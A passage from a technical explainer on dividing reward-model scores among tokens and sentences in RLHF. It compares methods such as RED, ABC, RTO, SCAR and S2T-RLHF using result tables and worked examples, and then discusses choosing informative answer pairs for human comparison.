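| Questions, LLaMA 3 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | not tested | 4.50 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| Summaries, LLaMA 3 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.99 |
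| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.62 | not tested | 1.67 |

ABC did worse than plain PPO in all four comparisons, which contradicts its inventors' results. RED always had the highest reward, but its answers weren't always better. GPT-4 preferred the trained LLaMA 3's summaries to those of the untrained model 78.5 per cent of the time with RED and 79 per cent without it.

In another test, Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. RED still beat PPO with the score given only at the end, even when the noise varied as much as the rewards. Random errors favour no particular token, so they cancel out, whereas ABC's bias towards certain tokens would not.

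### Log-ratios

Zhong and colleagues obtain token rewards from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a model π_dpo in this way and then rewards each token with

β₁ · log(π_dpo(y_t) / π_ref(y_t)).

A token's reward is 0.69β₁ if DPO has doubled its probability and −0.69β₁ if DPO has halved it.

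The reason this works as credit is that, for the best policy π* under the usual penalty,

β · log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

where V* is the best expected reward from a state after subtracting the penalty. A log-ratio therefore measures a token's reward plus the improvement in what can follow, much like an advantage. Over a whole answer the V* terms cancel except for the one at the prompt. DPO only approximates π*, however, and it learns from whole answers, so it inherits the ambiguity of per-step rewards.

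RTO also adds a reward model's score at the last token. Its total is thus different from the original score, and so may be its best policy. To find out what caused the gains, Zhong and colleagues moved the DPO rewards to the end of each sentence or of the whole answer. In another version, they subtracted the DPO total at the last token, which left only the reward model's score as the total. The table gives win rates on two tests in which a language model judges the answers, with corrections for length or style:

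| Where the credit arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, score at the end | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| DPO rewards at the end of the answer | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| DPO rewards at the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| DPO rewards at each token (RTO) | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| As RTO, but with the original total | 27.5% | 19.2% |

The three middle versions distribute the same DPO rewards differently, and earlier credit gave better results. The last row shows that the model could benefit without a new goal. This fits He and colleagues' theorem, since earlier credit can make learning faster or more stable without changing the update that exact values would give on average.

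RTO matched PPO's final AlpacaEval result with about an eighth of the training data. Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect large savings. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, with two options for each. Then 32 answers are enough to find the best one, rather than about a million, if the learner sees every token's reward and a strong model would write the best answer with probability at least 1/16. But this calculation compares having token rewards with not having them, whereas RTO has to estimate them from the same whole-answer comparisons that other methods use.

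### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide a joint payoff among players. Each player gets the average amount it adds over every possible order in which the players can join. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the tokens, phrases or sentences of an answer as the players and uses the reward model to score each subset, with blanks in place of the missing text.

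Suppose an answer has two sentences. The first scores 3 alone, the second scores 1 alone, and together they score 6. Adding the first sentence raises the score by 3 if the second is absent and by 6 − 1 = 5 if it is present, so the first sentence's share is the average, 4. Adding the second raises the score by 1 or by 6 − 3 = 3, so its share is 2. The two shares add up to the full score of 6. A sentence that lowers the score can have a negative share.

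An exact calculation needs 2^N scores for N players, or 1,024 for ten sentences. Cao and colleagues use an approximation that groups neighbouring pieces of text, so the number of scores grows only with N². The average test rewards over five runs were:

| Task | Score at the end | Equal shares | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
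| Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

A language model rated SCAR's summaries above those from standard RLHF in 61 per cent of comparisons and above ABC's in 60 per cent. For dialogue, the figures were 56 and 55 per cent.

Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR leaves the best policy unchanged. But like ABC, it gives earlier text a share that depends on later text. Suppose the first sentence again scores 3 alone. If the second sentence repeats it, the second also scores 3 alone and the two together still score 3, so the repetition gets (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. If the second sentence instead adds a useful new detail, it scores 1 alone and raises the total to 4, so it gets (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The answer with the detail is better, but an update that counts only the rewards from the second sentence onward favours the repetition.

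### Sentences first, then tokens

People usually object to a claim or a piece of advice, not to a token. Chen and colleagues argue that very fine credit can magnify the reward model's errors, so S2T-RLHF divides the score among sentences first. To measure a sentence's influence, it deletes one word at a time, up to three times, and records the changes in the score and in the sentence's numerical representation. A bargaining formula turns these measurements into a positive number u_i for each sentence, whose share is

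u_i / Σ_j u_j · R(x, y).

A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In training, S2T-RLHF doesn't pay out these shares as rewards. It uses them to scale the answer's overall advantage A:

A_t = A · [(1 − λ) + λ · clip(w_t / w̄)],

where w_t is the token's share of the total, w̄ is the average share, and clipping limits extreme ratios. This λ is a mixing weight, separate from PPO's.

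Suppose the wrong sentence gets 40 per cent of the total, λ is 0.5 and the ratio can't exceed 2. Each of the sentence's 20 tokens has four times the average share, but clipping reduces this ratio to 2, so the token's factor is 1.5. The other 180 tokens each have a factor of about 0.83. If A is −1, each token in the wrong sentence gets −1.5 and each of the others about −0.83. This is better than penalising every token equally, but far from the ideal. If the rest of the answer is good enough to make A positive, the tokens in the wrong sentence are reinforced the most, as can happen with ABC.

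Chen and colleagues trained two small models and had GPT-4o mini compare the answers. The rest of the comparisons were ties:

| Opponent | Gemma 2 2B: S2T-RLHF won / lost | Qwen3 4B: S2T-RLHF won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 58% / 28% | 57% / 30% |
| ABC | 51% / 32% | 51% / 32% |
| SCAR | 46% / 35% | 46% / 36% |

The bargaining formula contributed little to this. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave every sentence an equal share, and the win rate against standard RLHF fell only from 53.3 to 51.4 per cent. Using equal shares within each sentence lowered it to 48.5 per cent.

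The evidence that using sentences makes training more stable is weaker. In one run with a high learning rate, the rewards under ABC and SCAR fell below zero while those under S2T-RLHF did not. Over three runs at the normal rate, S2T-RLHF had the smallest average fluctuations in PPO's objective, but the spread was larger than the differences between methods.

### Which methods keep the original goal?

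If the token rewards of every answer add up to its original score, each policy's total reward is unchanged, so the best policy stays the same. The update keeps its average direction only if the rewards for earlier tokens don't depend on later tokens.

| Method | Total credit | Best policy | Average update with exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Original score | Unchanged | May change |
| RED | Original score minus the prompt's score | Unchanged | Unchanged |
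| RTO | Original score plus DPO rewards | May change | May change |
| RTO with the original total | Original score | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| SCAR | Original score | Unchanged | May change |
| S2T-RLHF | Original score, before scaling and clipping | No proof | May change |

ABC, RED and SCAR can also mix their token rewards with a score at the end of the answer. With ABC and SCAR, mixing reduces any distortion but delays more of the credit.

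### The cost of each step

Most of these experiments give every method the same number of training steps, but the steps take different amounts of time. Chen and colleagues timed four methods on the same hardware:

| Method | Seconds per step | Steps per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 11.7 | 308 |
| ABC | 13.2 | 272 |
| S2T-RLHF | 21.2 | 170 |
| SCAR | 27.0 | 133 |

Standard RLHF could take 81 per cent more steps than S2T-RLHF in the same time, so the win rates above don't show which method is better for a given amount of computing. Cao and colleagues plotted reward against computing time for summaries, using only one run of each method. In the same computing time, SCAR reached a lower reward than ABC when it credited single tokens, but a higher one when it credited phrases.

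Sampling is a more direct way to estimate credit, but it can take even more computation. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes VinePPO, which stops at a point in the answer, writes several continuations from there and averages their scores. This average replaces the estimate from PPO's critic, and VinePPO did better than PPO on two sets of mathematics problems. For the 200-token answer, writing eight continuations from the start of each sentence would take about 8,800 tokens, as many as 44 more answers. In the earlier example with ten independent sentences, 36 ordinary answers were enough to detect the effect of any one sentence.

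Finer credit does seem to help when a single error can ruin a long argument. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) compared GRPO with and without token rewards under otherwise identical settings. The gains came mostly on competition-level problems, and token rewards also improved models that had stopped learning when rewarded only for the final result. The token rewards came from a process reward model, which evaluates intermediate steps, so He and colleagues' question about extra information applies here too.

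Finding no benefit from finer credit can also be misleading. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) examines methods that weight tokens by the language model's own output, for example by how improbable each token was. Many researchers save memory with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only a small addition. The outputs then change so little that the weights may become nearly equal, or settle on a few irrelevant tokens. Lafuente-Mercado suggests checking the effective share of tokens, 1/(T · Σ w_t²), where T is the number of tokens and the weights w_t add up to 1. If the 20 tokens of the wrong sentence share all the weight equally, this is 0.1. If all 200 tokens have equal weight, it is 1, and the experiment hasn't tested finer credit.

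### Which answers should people compare?

Better ways of dividing a reward model's score among tokens don't reduce the number of comparisons needed to train that model. To need fewer comparisons, the agent has to choose more informative pairs. Two random answers from the same language model are often about equally good, which makes a person's choice between them nearly random.

Double Thompson sampling chooses two answers much as DPS chooses two policies. The agent can keep several reward models that fit the existing comparisons but score new answers differently. It draws a model at random twice, each time selecting the candidate answer that the model scores highest. It then asks a person to compare the two selected answers.

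Suppose there are 100 candidate answers and ten reward models, of which six rank answer A highest, three rank B highest and one ranks C highest. Two random draws from these models give the same top answer 46 per cent of the time, in which case the agent draws again. Otherwise it asks about A and B in 67 per cent of cases, A and C in 22 per cent, and B and C in 11 per cent. A random choice among the 4,950 possible pairs would almost never pick one of these three. The saving in questions depends on the reward models disagreeing where they are uncertain. If they all make the same mistake, the agent won't ask about it.

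Another approach is to favour answers that might turn out to be very good. Exploratory Preference Optimization does this by adding one term to DPO's loss:

−Σ log σ(β · log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β · log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))) + α · Σ log π(ỹ).

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer in a comparison, y⁻ is the other one, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the answers ỹ come from the reference model. Training minimises the loss, so the last term, with a small positive α, makes the reference model's typical answers less likely. This leaves more probability for unfamiliar answers, and the next comparisons will show if any of these are bad.

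This matters most when good answers are rare. If the reference model writes the best kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts, an agent that only samples from it needs 5,000 comparisons on average before a person sees one. Exploration can shorten the search if earlier comparisons give some hint of what a better answer looks like, but it takes more computing time. In the example with 100 candidates, the agent writes and scores 98 answers that nobody reads for every pair it shows to a person.
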